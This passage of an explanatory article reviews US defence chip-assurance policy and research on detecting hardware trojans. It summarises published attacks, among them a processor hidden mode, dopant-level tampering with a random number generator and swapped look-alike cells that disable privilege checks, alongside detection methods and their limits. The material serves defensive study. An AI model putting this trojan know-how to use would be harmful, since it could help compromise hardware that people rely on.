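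The panel criticized the alternative, "quantifiable assurance," almost as strongly. It called the name a misnomer because "assurance cannot be measured or quantified." Evidence can make a buyer more or less confident, but it doesn't produce a score. The panel is right for now, because a meaningful number would require knowing roughly how often attackers tamper with chips and how often the checks catch them, and neither figure exists. RAMP's reviewers had treated every threat as equally likely and equally harmful.

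The panel recommended an assurance case instead of a score. An assurance case is a written claim about a chip, with the argument for it, the evidence, and the assumptions it depends on, so a reader can dispute a particular step.

The panel rejected the choice between the two approaches as a "false dichotomy". Factory data can show what happened to a wafer, which clearances cannot, but it cannot keep a classified design from someone without a clearance. Old plants with little automation have few records worth analysing, while extra controls on staff at a highly automated plant would be expensive and add little. The panel wanted military programs to choose what to add to a commercial process: integrity checks, compliance with export rules, and protection for classified designs. It had seen estimates for protecting classified designs ranging from $200 million to $5 billion and considered none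 of them credible without supporting analysis.

The most surprising finding concerns where tampering is likely. The panel rated each stage of a custom chip's life as follows:

| Stage | Likelihood of tampering | Risk from tampering | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium | Medium to high | Depends on the program |
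| Mask making | Low | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer manufacture | Low | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium to high |
| Testing of finished chips | High | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | High | High | Depends on the program |

The panel considered the consequences of tampering high at every stage, so the stages differ in risk only because they differ in likelihood. It rated masks and wafers low because an attacker would find it extremely difficult to change the chip or the process at an advanced plant without detection, and because such plants guard their customers' designs so closely that almost any other target would be easier. It concluded that the Pentagon had put most of its effort into the safest stages and very little into the most exposed ones. More security for masks and wafers should not be the priority for new funding.

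This low rating contradicts two earlier assessments. The Defense Science Board rated mask making as very high risk in 2005, and Sisejkovic and colleagues put foundries among the greatest threats. Part of the disagreement is probably about who the attacker is. The panel's reasoning fits an intruder or a single bad employee in an otherwise honest factory, where the company's own checks would expose the change. It does not fit a factory whose management is the attacker, or one under orders from its government, so the low rating offers little reassurance to a buyer who distrusts the foundry itself.

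The ratings are also expert judgements not based on incident figures, although the panel heard classified briefings that may have influenced them. They apply to digital custom chips made on recent processes. The panel's membership is another reason for some caution. Microsoft, Intel and Raytheon all took part in RAMP and had employees on the panel, which recommended spending more on such pilots. GlobalFoundries and the agency that accredits suppliers gave briefings but had no members. However, the panel also included two NSA officials and a manager from Sandia, and its criticism of quantifiable assurance was fairly harsh.

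In response to the Pentagon's demand for proof, the panel advised it to keep the Trusted Foundry for secrecy while developing the data method for integrity. The panel accepted that the newer method was less mature but said it was wrong to use this as "an excuse to fail to act." It also noted that the Pentagon's work on quantifiable assurance left out off-the-shelf parts, which make up most of the chips in US weapons.

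### The NSA's three levels

A program manager still has to decide how much to check a particular chip. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) provides a scale for this, for both custom and programmable chips. The levels describe how much protection a chip needs, not how much it has.

The starting point is the harm if the whole system fails or an enemy subverts it:

- At Level 1, the failure meaningfully reduces a government capability, but essential military operations can continue.
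- At Level 2, the consequences are grave and may degrade essential operations. Backup systems exist, and the failure does not spread across many other systems.
- At Level 3, the consequences are extremely grave. The failure interrupts essential operations, may spread immediately across many systems, and may threaten the existence of the US government.

Each critical component starts at the level of the system that contains it. Analysts can then lower that level if the component matters less. In a Level 3 system, a component stays at Level 3 if its failure would end the mission or degrade it unacceptably. It drops to Level 2 if the damage would be partial and acceptable, and to Level 1 if the damage would be negligible.

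A component's minor role is not enough to justify a lower level, because an attacker may use a minor part to reach a major one. The NSA gives the example of a simple component that distributes power. It handles nothing sensitive, but subverting it could be catastrophic. A networked component should have at least as high a level as any other component that trusts its input or connects to it without a filter.

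The rule is hard to apply even in the NSA's own example, an aeroplane rated at Level 3. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022) was surprised that the ground speed sensor was at Level 1, the flight controls at Level 2, and only encrypted communications at Level 3. If the flight controls act on the sensor's readings, the sensor should have the same level as the controls unless something filters the connection.

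The level determines which attacks a program must guard against. The NSA rates an attack on three measures of what it requires from the attacker and two measures of how useful it is. The attacks that require the least or are most useful to the attacker are on the left of the table.

| Factor | Cheapest or most useful | Middle | Costliest or least useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One available point of access | One difficult point, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
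| Technology | Already public | Low risk to develop | Feasible in principle |
| Investment | Minimal | A large team from several disciplines | A national priority |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts a system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | Attacker can aim and control it | Affects only some systems | Blind, with an unpredictable result |

Level 1 concentrates on cheap, useful attacks, and the higher levels add more expensive or less controllable ones. For example, a foundry employee could swap a standard cell. The technique is public and needs little money, so it scores as a serious threat on those factors. But the employee may not know what the chip does or where it will go, which would make the attack blind. At Level 3, the NSA recommends a full analysis of each system to decide which blind attacks to worry about.

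This way of ranking threats can leave out the threat of a dishonest maker. The NSA's guidance for programmable chips (FPGAs) lists ten categories of threat, one of which is an adversary who modifies a whole family of chips when it is first designed. The Level 3 guide, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), includes this threat. The Level 1 guide, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), lists the category but states that it is not a threat at that level, and calls only for programs to report which chips they use. The choice is defensible, since altering an entire product line is a costly way to attack a minor system, but it means that the buyer at Level 1 assumes nobody has tampered with the basic design.

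### The 2026 guidance for custom chips

The NSA covered programmable chips first and fully custom chips, known as application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), four years later. On 25 August 2026 it published a catalogue of threats to ASICs and a guide to Level 1. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue sorts attacks into 18 categories and that guides to the other two levels will follow. The categories include tampering with the requirements, computer systems, design software and bought-in blocks, all of which an attacker can reach before a foundry receives anything. According to Rambus, the NSA's list of possible entry points also includes the masks' source files, wafer manufacture, testing, packaging, delivery and even the user's documentation.

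The guide keeps the five factors from 2022 and the existing duty to use accredited suppliers. The new material applies when accredited suppliers do only part of the job, which must be common, since few of them offer advanced processes. The program should then add its own checks on every activity that accredited suppliers do not perform.

Suppose an accredited foundry manufactures a chip that contains an encryption block from an ordinary commercial vendor. The program's managers would first work out what an attacker could gain through the block and who could have altered it, then choose from the several protections the guide offers for each threat. According to PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, the guide treats bought-in encryption blocks as untrusted, so designers should have them verified independently. The company also describes checking the layout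 after the designer has sent it to the foundry, which could catch an altered file that production records would miss.

The program office and its contractors remain responsible and have to judge their own threats. This lets them match their effort to the danger, but it requires expertise that the 2023 panel found in short supply. The panel reported that many programs did not know what the JFAC laboratories could do for them, and that the laboratories lacked the resources to assess components for every program.

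The guide mainly covers a single chip in its own package. Multi-chip packages are outside its primary scope, and Rambus adds that the software and firmware running on the chip are too. One of RAMP's three designs was a chiplet, so the Pentagon's own prototypes already go beyond that scope.

No common standard yet specifies what evidence a foundry or a block vendor should supply. The 2023 panel found none for chip assurance. In January 2026, participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, were still asking for shared terminology and tiers of assurance, according to its *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026). Without a standard, each program has to negotiate for data separately, often with a company that would be little affected by losing its order.

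Buyers of off-the-shelf chips have even less bargaining power. In 2022 the NSA announced guides for such chips at all three levels, but its list of published reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes none. These buyers have to look for evidence in the chip itself.

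## Electrical tests for hidden circuits

An electrical test runs a finished chip and looks for signs of a trojan in its outputs or side channels. In 2005 the Defense Science Board doubted that the Pentagon could rely on such tests, but it had little evidence either way. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then set out to measure what they could do. Its *TRUST* program admitted only methods with measurable results and judged them by the probability of detection, which is the share of altered chips that a test flags, and the probability of a false alarm, which is the share of clean chips that it flags. Both measures are needed because a test could detect every trojan simply by flagging every chip.

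DARPA planned three one-year phases. In each new phase, testers had to examine more transistors in less time, detect a larger share of changes, and reject fewer good chips. DARPA counted any change to a chip as something to detect, whether or not it looked malicious. With this rule, testers don't have to guess what an attacker wants, but they need a golden reference.

### Fingerprints from power draw

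Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed a way to check a whole batch of chips while destroying only a few of them:

1. Take a few chips from the batch, run them on the same inputs, and record a side channel such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emission.
2. Work out the typical signal and how much it normally differs between chips because of process variation and measurement noise. Together these form the batch's fingerprint.
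3. Take the sampled chips apart to confirm that they match the design.
4. Run the remaining chips on the same inputs, and use a statistical test to find any that differ from the fingerprint by more than the normal amount.

In simulations of power draw, the method found trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require designing the chips differently.

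A power test can miss a small trojan because clean chips also differ in how much power they draw. Suppose a trojan draws 0.1% of a chip's power, and the power draw of clean chips has a standard deviation of 3%. The trojan raises the reading by only about 0.03 standard deviations. If the tester sets the threshold so that 1% of clean chips fail, about 1.1% of infected chips fail, so the test is hardly better than picking chips at random.

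Now suppose the tester can measure a region that covers 1% of the chip and draws 1% of its power. If the whole trojan is inside that region, it adds 10% to the region's power. With the same 3% variation, the trojan shifts the reading by 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, standard deviations. Testers can get local readings by holding a small probe over one spot, by measuring separate power connections, or by choosing inputs that leave the rest of the chip idle.

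The improvement comes with more false alarms, because the tester doesn't know where the trojan is and has to check all 100 regions. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a clean region fails only 0.135% of the time, but about 13% of clean chips have at least one region that fails. The test would detect about 63% of infected chips. Raising the threshold until only 1% of clean chips fail reduces detection to about 35%. These figures assume that regions vary independently and by only 3% each. Small regions may well vary more, because random differences average out less over fewer transistors.

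### A processor with a hidden mode

One trojan that Agrawal and colleagues simulated used 406 gates to count clock cycles inside an encryption circuit and then switch off parts of the circuit so that the key leaked. It could do nothing else. In 2008 King, Tucek and colleagues showed in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* that a small trojan could instead support attacks that someone chooses later. They altered the code of an open-source processor and ran the modified processor, with Linux, on a programmable chip.

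One version adds 959 gates, or 0.05%. When a secret sequence of bytes appears, the processor stops keeping ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. An attacker who can run any program on the machine can then take control of it. The other version, which the National Academies describe, adds 1,341 gates and has a hidden mode. An attacker can load a small program into this mode by sending a network message that the operating system discards as unwanted. King and colleagues used the mode to make the computer accept a master password and, in simulation, to steal other users' passwords.

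Testing outputs is unlikely to reveal either version. The secret sequence can be as long as the attacker likes, and King and colleagues calculate that even a modest processor has 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible internal states.

Side channels are more promising, though mostly once an attack is under way. The hidden mode occupies part of the processor's cache, its fast local memory, which slows other programs. Test programs ran 13% slower on average when the researchers left the mode on permanently, but only 1.34% slower when the hidden program removed itself after one login. An intruder who logged in with the real administrator's password and stole the same file caused a 1.32% slowdown, so the trojan itself added almost no delay.

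Before the message arrives, a tester can measure only the dormant gates. In this processor they make up about one part in 1,300, just within the range that Agrawal and colleagues reported. In a processor with a billion gates, the same trojan would be about one part in 750,000. An attacker could also build the trojan from circuits that draw the same power whatever they are doing. Such circuits are bulky, but the attacker would have to use them only for the trojan.

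A more basic problem for fingerprinting is that King and colleagues changed the design code, so the reference chips would contain the trojan too, and the rest of the batch would match them.

### Exercising rare signals

Testers who have the list of gates can target the rarely active signals that attackers tend to combine into triggers. MERO, a method from 2009, finds these signals and generates inputs that drive each one to its rare value many times. This makes the trigger's combination much more likely to occur by chance, even though the tester doesn't know which signals it includes.

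Suppose a trigger needs four independent signals that each take their rare value 1% of the time. Random inputs would produce the combination about once in 100 million tries. If better inputs raised each probability to 20%, it would occur about once in 625 tries.

Buyers of off-the-shelf processors have no such list, but *COVERT* describes a way to derive a substitute from a similar processor with a public design. The researchers simulated the public design running ordinary programs and looked for signals that were rarely active. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model translated each signal into an event that a programmer would recognise, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address, and then wrote a program to cause that event. If the program failed, software returned the error to the model for another attempt.

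The researchers tried the finished programs on two other open-source processors, which stood in for purchased chips. On a processor with the same instruction set, the programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events, or 83%. They caused 100% of those in the part that decodes instructions and 79% in the parts that fetch instructions and access memory. On a simpler processor with a different instruction set, translated versions caused 86 of 101 such events. Triggers that need several events were harder to activate, and coverage of them fell to about 60% in the part that fetches instructions.

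This is impressive coverage for someone without the design, but the researchers didn't hide a trojan in the processors to test whether the programs would expose it. They confirmed each event by looking inside a simulation. A buyer with a real chip can't do that, and would still have to notice the payload's effect. The list of events also leaves out signals that never changed while the ordinary programs ran on the public design, and an attacker would find those signals especially attractive.

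### Trojans with little or no extra logic

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trojan designed to escape both side-channel measurement and tests of a chip's behaviour. The paper also describes a trade-off in earlier attacks. An elaborate trigger needs extra logic, which inspection or side channels may reveal, while a trojan without such a trigger can be tiny but is always active, so its behaviour reveals it.

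A2 avoids the trade-off by replacing most of the trigger's logic with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and leaks it when the wire is idle, so only unusually frequent switching fills it. The trojan then changes one stored bit, which gives an ordinary program an administrator's powers. The attack can be as small as one gate. Yang and colleagues built a real processor containing the trojan, and a varied set of ordinary programs did not trigger it.

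Methods such as MERO are poorly suited to finding this trigger because they target rare values, and here each value on the wire is ordinary and only the rate of switching is unusual. A capacitor also needs far less power and space than a digital counter, which would have to keep switching to count. But A2 adds parts that are not in the original layout, so someone who compares the chip with that layout under a microscope may still find it.

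A foundry can also tamper with a chip without adding any circuitry. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) changed the doping of a few existing transistors so that some circuits always gave the same output, but left all the wires and transistors in place. They worked with layouts and simulations and did not manufacture a chip.

One trojan targeted a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption programs use such numbers as keys. The generator produces each number by encrypting a secret 128-bit value with a secret 128-bit key, so an outsider faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The trojan fixes the whole key and most of the value. If only 32 bits of the value still vary, an attacker who knows the fixed bits has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities to try. At a billion tries a second, that takes about four seconds,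 compared with roughly 10²² years for the untouched generator.

The numbers still look random because good encryption turns similar inputs into very different outputs. With 32 varying bits, they passed NIST's standard statistical tests. The generator also tests itself each time it starts, by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored one. Becker and colleagues point out that an attacker can search for fixed bits that produce the right checksum, which takes a few billion simulated tries. The altered generator then passes its own test, which still catches ordinary manufacturing faults. Intel had left out the usual test connections because someone might use them to spy on the generator, so there were few other ways to check it.

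Changed doping also threatens the third step of fingerprinting, in which testers take apart a few chips to confirm that they are clean. Ordinary microscope images show wires and transistors but usually not doping. If the foundry altered the whole batch, the testers could approve infected chips and then use them as the standard for the rest. Becker and colleagues conceded that special equipment might reveal the doping, but thought this method impractical for a chip with millions of transistors. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can distinguish the two types of doping and so reveal the trojan.

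### Comparing a chip with itself

A buyer without a clean chip for comparison can compare recordings of the same chip at different times. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) assumes that a trojan changes a chip's electromagnetic emissions when it activates. Recordings from an infected chip should then fall into two groups, depending on whether the trojan was active. Process variation matters much less because every recording comes from the same chip.

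The researchers loaded an encryption circuit onto a programmable chip, once without a trojan and once with each of four trojans. A probe 1.25 millimetres wide recorded emissions above the chip's busiest area during 1,000 encryptions. Software turned each recording into a picture of its frequencies over time. An image-recognition network reduced each picture to 512 numbers, and further statistical steps reduced those to one. The method flags a chip if two bell curves fit the final numbers clearly better than one does and the smaller of the two resulting groups contains at least 20% of the recordings.

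The clean circuit produced one group, and each of the four trojans produced two. The smaller groups held about 50%, 40%, 21% and 35% of the recordings. Tahghigh and Salmani conclude that the method is reliable, but their experiment was much easier than a real inspection because they knew the triggers and supplied them often. In practice, they expect a triggered trojan to show up in only 2 to 5% of recordings, and such a chip would count as clean under their own 20% rule.

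The trojan at 21% was active in 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, or 10.6%, according to the schedule of inputs, so the smaller group included at least 100 recordings made while it was inactive. If the method had sorted the recordings correctly, this trojan would have fallen below the 20% threshold. The experiment also included only one clean circuit, too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

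Even a better version would need something like *COVERT* to activate the trigger. It would also miss a trojan that is always active, since all the recordings would then look alike.

### Known trojans and adaptive attackers

Some researchers train neural networks to recognise trojans in a chip's list of gates before anyone makes the chip. This could help a designer who has bought blocks from an untrusted vendor, if the vendor supplies them in readable form. The researchers usually train the networks on Trust-Hub, the public collection of practice trojans that Shakya and colleagues helped build. Its largest circuits have tens of thousands of gates, whereas commercial designs can have tens or hundreds of millions.

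*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) took three detectors trained on this collection and tested them on seven larger designs. A language model first wrote a library of triggers and payloads, which people then reviewed. The triggers included unusual sequences of states and long periods without a certain event. The payloads were harmless stand-ins, and software checked that each insertion left the design's normal behaviour unchanged.

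The researchers decided where to put the trojans using SCOAP, a method that estimates how hard each signal is to set or observe. An AND gate outputs 1 only when every input is 1, so the effort of producing a 1 is the sum of the efforts of setting each input to 1, plus one. Producing a 0 takes only the effort of setting the easiest input to 0, plus one. If a gate has 16 inputs that each take one unit of effort to set, its output takes 17 units to set to 1 and 2 to set to 0. Testers can use these scores to choose which signals to exercise, and attackers can use them to choose where to hide a trojan.

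The detectors did badly:

| Detector | Result on the larger designs |
|---|---|
| HW2VEC | Picked the wrong region in the smallest design (184,000 connections), did no better than chance on the rarest signals in the next (426,000), and could not load those with more than 2 million |
| Netwise | Loaded all seven, but became less sensitive on the four largest |
| NetVGE | Found some of the affected regions in large designs, with an overall accuracy of 49–70% |

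Members of the same team had developed Netwise and NetVGE, so they had no obvious reason to make either look bad. Popryho and colleagues blame the detectors' structure as well as the training data. A trigger and its payload can be many gates apart, and detectors that split a design into pieces to save memory may cut the path from trigger to payload.

Even a much better detector would leave engineers with a lot of work, because trojans are such a small part of a design. The largest design has 1.78 million nodes, and a trojan would typically make up well under 0.1% of them. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean nodes would produce about 17,800 false leads and at most 1,780 real ones.

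High scores on public collections of known trojans can also be misleading, because a 95% detection rate would carry over to real attacks only if attackers chose similar trojans. An adaptive attacker, who knows the test and designs around it, can download the same detectors, try many trojans against them, and keep one that they miss. Scanners for backdoors in neural networks have the same problem.

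The choice of test attacks can hide this problem. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) reports 100% detection for a small circuit that checks each instruction as the processor fetches it. The checker stores a few check bits for every instruction in a program and raises an alarm if the fetched instruction doesn't match them. But Palumbo and Salvador imitated trojans by changing addresses or instructions at random. An attacker who knew the formula for the check bits could look for a harmful instruction that matches them, as Becker and colleagues did with a checksum.

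Known trojans are still useful for ruling methods out. A test that misses public examples is unlikely to find a new trojan, while one that detects them may also catch careless attackers. DARPA's decision to count any change as a signal also helps, since the tester doesn't need examples of trojans to learn from. But an attacker can still choose the kind of change that the instruments measure least well.

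### The 7-nanometre contest

Trippel and colleagues counted the gaps left after designers crowd a layout to keep trojans out. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) went further in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* by having people attack defended layouts. Four teams totaling 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours defending six encryption circuits. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert 36 trojans.

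The teams worked with an academic model of a 7-nanometre process and commercial design software. They could not use filler cells, which occupy empty space but have no logical function, because an attacker can remove them. Instead they shrank the chips, added working components, and moved cells to break up the gaps. Every layout had to keep its original function, meet its timing limits, and follow all manufacturing rules.

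The organisers asked the attackers to write new trojans, partly because Trust-Hub has few of the kind that a foundry might add and recent work has questioned its validity. They also wanted to stop the defenders from preparing for particular trojans. Each new trojan increased the number of cells by less than 0.5%. The attackers inserted them with the standard software for late corrections to a design. This software could recover space by removing surplus components and shrinking oversized gates.

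In one circuit, the winning team eliminated every gap of 20 or more adjoining free sites. The attackers still inserted a trojan that leaks secret data, without breaking any manufacturing rules. This contradicts earlier claims that a sufficiently crowded layout leaves no room for a trojan. However, most insertions during the contest broke some rule, for example by placing wires too close together, so a foundry probably could not have made those chips.

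After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried again on the layouts of the three best teams. Of 108 insertions, 18 now worked automatically, compared with one before. The other 90 broke manufacturing rules, but the attackers judged that they could repair about 81% of these by hand. Knechtel and colleagues therefore put the overall success rate at 84%. This rate seems to be partly an estimate, because the attackers repaired some layouts and then used a rule of thumb that a layout with more than 30 violations can't be fixed.

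The organisers also gave the attackers an advantage by telling them which parts of each circuit held sensitive data and what its timing limits were, which a foundry employee might have to work out. Nobody manufactured the chips or ran electrical tests on them. The organisers accept that such tests might have exposed these trojans, which the attackers had not designed to avoid detection.

The winning team's layouts lost the most protection when the attackers changed their methods. Recorded violations fell by 61% on these layouts, from 75 to 29, compared with 44% for the three teams together. The defence that worked best against the original attacks was partly specific to them. The defenders had no chance to respond to the new attacks, but a real designer is in the same position, because the layout has to be finished before it goes to the foundry, where an attacker can study it before deciding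 what to change.

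## Comparing finished chips with their layouts under a microscope

Once the chips come back from the foundry, the designer can check for changes by having an analyst take one apart, photograph the circuit and compare the pictures with the layout. The analyst doesn't need to find the trigger, because even a dormant trojan is present on the silicon. The Defense Science Board dismissed reverse engineering in 2005 without citing a trial. German and Belgian researchers published a trial in 2023, along with their images and software.

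### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues divided the work between one team that made changes and another that tried to find them. Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the layouts instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The other team then looked for mismatches between the chips and the layouts without knowing what he had changed or where. This is a fair test because a mismatch looks the same whether the chip or the layout was changed.

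Each layout had ten changes at random positions. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the altered layout showed only filler, as if a foundry had added the cell. In the other six, the chip and the altered layout had different working cells of the same size. One slide reverses these numbers, but the results and the description of the public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, both give four added and six replaced. Across the four chips, that makes 16 added cells and 24 replaced ones.

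The cells are underneath a chip's wiring, so the team worked from the back. They milled and etched away the silicon and took several thousand overlapping pictures with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, corrected the slight distortion this caused, and cut out each cell so it could be matched with its label in the layout.

To find added cells, the software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections between layers, where the layout showed filler cells. Vias appear as bright spots, and filler cells have none. To find replaced cells, the software took one cell of each type as a reference and flagged any other cell with the same label that looked different.

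| Process | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

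The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. A person would have to check 554 cells out of 3.4 million, which is manageable. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and a clean room would prevent many of those. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair can cover a whole row of cells.

The method did worse at 28 nm than its overall score suggests, finding only three of the six replaced cells. Six cells are too few to measure a detection rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. But replacement is the more worrying kind of change, because the attacker doesn't need any empty space.

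Imaging took one to two days per chip because the chips were small and the team photographed only one layer. At the 28 nm rate, a 100 mm² chip would take one microscope about five months. The pictures also show where each cell is but not the wiring above. An attacker who rerouted a wire without changing any cell would go undetected unless the analysts also stripped and photographed the metal layers.

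### Cells that look alike and do the opposite

Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and algorithms would find the three missed cells. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to test whether image quality was the problem.

The method reduces each cell to the positions of its vias. For every type of cell, it lines up 50 examples and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, which removes dust and noise. It scores the similarity of two types as the share of vias that match. If two types have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A cell on the chip is suspicious when it fits another type's pattern clearly better than its own.

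This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. It wasn't a blind test, however, since Moos, who had altered the layouts, was also an author of the second study. The effect on false alarms was mixed:

| Process | False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | More than 5,000 |
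| 40 nm | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 |

The paper's text describes an improvement on three of the four chips, but its figures show an improvement on only two. In images of the 65 nm chip, the software misidentified bright specks as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest running both methods together, because the older one works better on such images.

Moos had chosen his replacements at random, but a real attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all cells with the same width but different functions. In the 28 nm library, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each. The 65 nm library had none, although its closest pair scored 0.97.

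The two cells in most of these pairs give opposite outputs. In several sizes, an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, looks the same from the back as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Some XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, also look the same as XNOR gates, which output 1 when the inputs match. About 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip belong to one of the five identical-looking pairs, and an attacker could swap any of them for its counterpart without changing the via pattern.

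Sharper images don't help distinguish identical patterns. Cells at 28 nm are also more alike in general, with an average similarity of 0.5 compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the older libraries. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow in newer processes. This is a guess based on a single 28 nm library, but it is reasonable because smaller cells have more regular structures.

### A backdoor made of swapped cells

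Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor, to find out what an attacker could do with such pairs. A processor checks whether the running program has permission for each sensitive operation. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made this check always succeed. Any program could then read encryption keys or bypass the checks on the computer's startup software. The swapped cells have identical connections, so no wires had to move. The researchers verified the designs in simulation but did not manufacture them.

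The backdoor has no trigger, so the first ordinary program to attempt a forbidden operation would succeed and expose it. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

They also call both versions visually undetectable, a claim that is more convincing at 28 nm than at 65 nm. When they tested the ten most similar pairs at 65 nm, their method missed about half of the swaps for two pairs and roughly 20% or fewer for the rest. Even if each of the three swaps had a 50% chance of escaping detection, all three would escape only one time in eight. But the analyst would have to pick out the detected swaps from more than 5,000 false alarms.

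Designers can prevent this attack with little overhead. Dorschel and colleagues laid out the 28 nm processor again without the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs. This increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%, and worsened timing by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would stand out because nothing in the layout would look like it. The researchers also want foundries to draw libraries in which no two types share a via pattern.

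All of this assumes an attacker who can only replace a cell with another from the same library. Dorschel and colleagues chose this limit for two reasons. Such an attack doesn't need the whole factory's cooperation, and they write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against a foundry with full control, which could change almost anything, including the doping of individual transistors.

That may be slightly too pessimistic, since they acknowledge that special electron microscopy can reveal doping. But they expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip, and it would address only one of the ways the foundry could tamper with the chip. A clean result from their method is good evidence that nobody swapped cells, but much weaker evidence that the foundry is honest.

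### How many chips to destroy

Inspection destroys the chip, so the chips that go into a radar are always ones that nobody has inspected. The buyer has to judge them from a sample. If a share p of a large batch is altered and the buyer picks n chips at random, then

chance of missing the tampering = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the batch is altered, inspecting 100 chips misses the tampering about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance of catching it requires inspecting 299 chips, which at 36 hours each is about 15 months of continuous imaging on one microscope. These figures assume that inspecting an altered chip always reveals the alteration. If it does so only half the time, the buyer needs to inspect 598 chips for the same 95% chance.

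For a smaller order, the buyer has to destroy fewer chips but a larger share of the order. In a batch of 1,000 chips with 10 altered, the buyer would have to destroy 258 chips, more than a quarter of the order, for the same 95% chance.

The arithmetic matters less for the attack that Dorschel and colleagues study. A foundry prints every chip from the same masks, so if someone swaps a cell in the layout file, the whole batch has the change and one good inspection can find it. To alter only 1% of the chips, an attacker would need a second set of masks or would have to substitute different chips later, during packaging or delivery. A second set is expensive, but a government could afford it. Coleman's panel thought tampering was much more likely during packaging than during wafer manufacture.

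A mask often carries several copies of a chip, so an attacker has the cheaper option of altering only some of them. Altering one copy in ten would affect 10% of the batch, and the buyer would need to inspect 29 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

The sample also has to be random, because a maker that chose the chips for inspection could hand over clean ones. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on a forum run by the blockchain company Flashbots, suggests registering every chip in a batch and using public random numbers to decide which to destroy and which to sell.

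The workshop participants also discussed buyers who rely on someone else's inspection. Once the chip is gone, these buyers have only the inspector's word for what was in it. One suggestion was to mix in deliberately altered chips and see whether the inspector reports them. This would catch a lazy inspector, but it needs the manufacturer's cooperation and creates a new opening for attack. The participants did not work out a complete procedure.

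### X-rays

A scan that left the chip intact would remove the sampling problem, because the buyer could check every chip before using it. X-rays can already produce sharp enough images. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images of part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nm, much finer than a 28 nm cell.

The sample in that experiment was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip. *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* explains that the beam needs access from all sides, so preparing the sample damages the chip even though the imaging does not. Someone also has to choose which part of the chip to examine before cutting. Laminography avoids the need to cut out a small sample by rotating a flat one at a tilt.

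The sharpest images also require a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and few chip buyers could send every delivery to one. Laboratory X-ray machines are much weaker. Commercial ones typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is too coarse to tell one modern cell from another.

*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on a better laboratory machine at NIST. An electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample and produces X-rays from a spot less than 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays spread out as they travel, so a detector about 26 centimetres away receives an image magnified 25,000 times.

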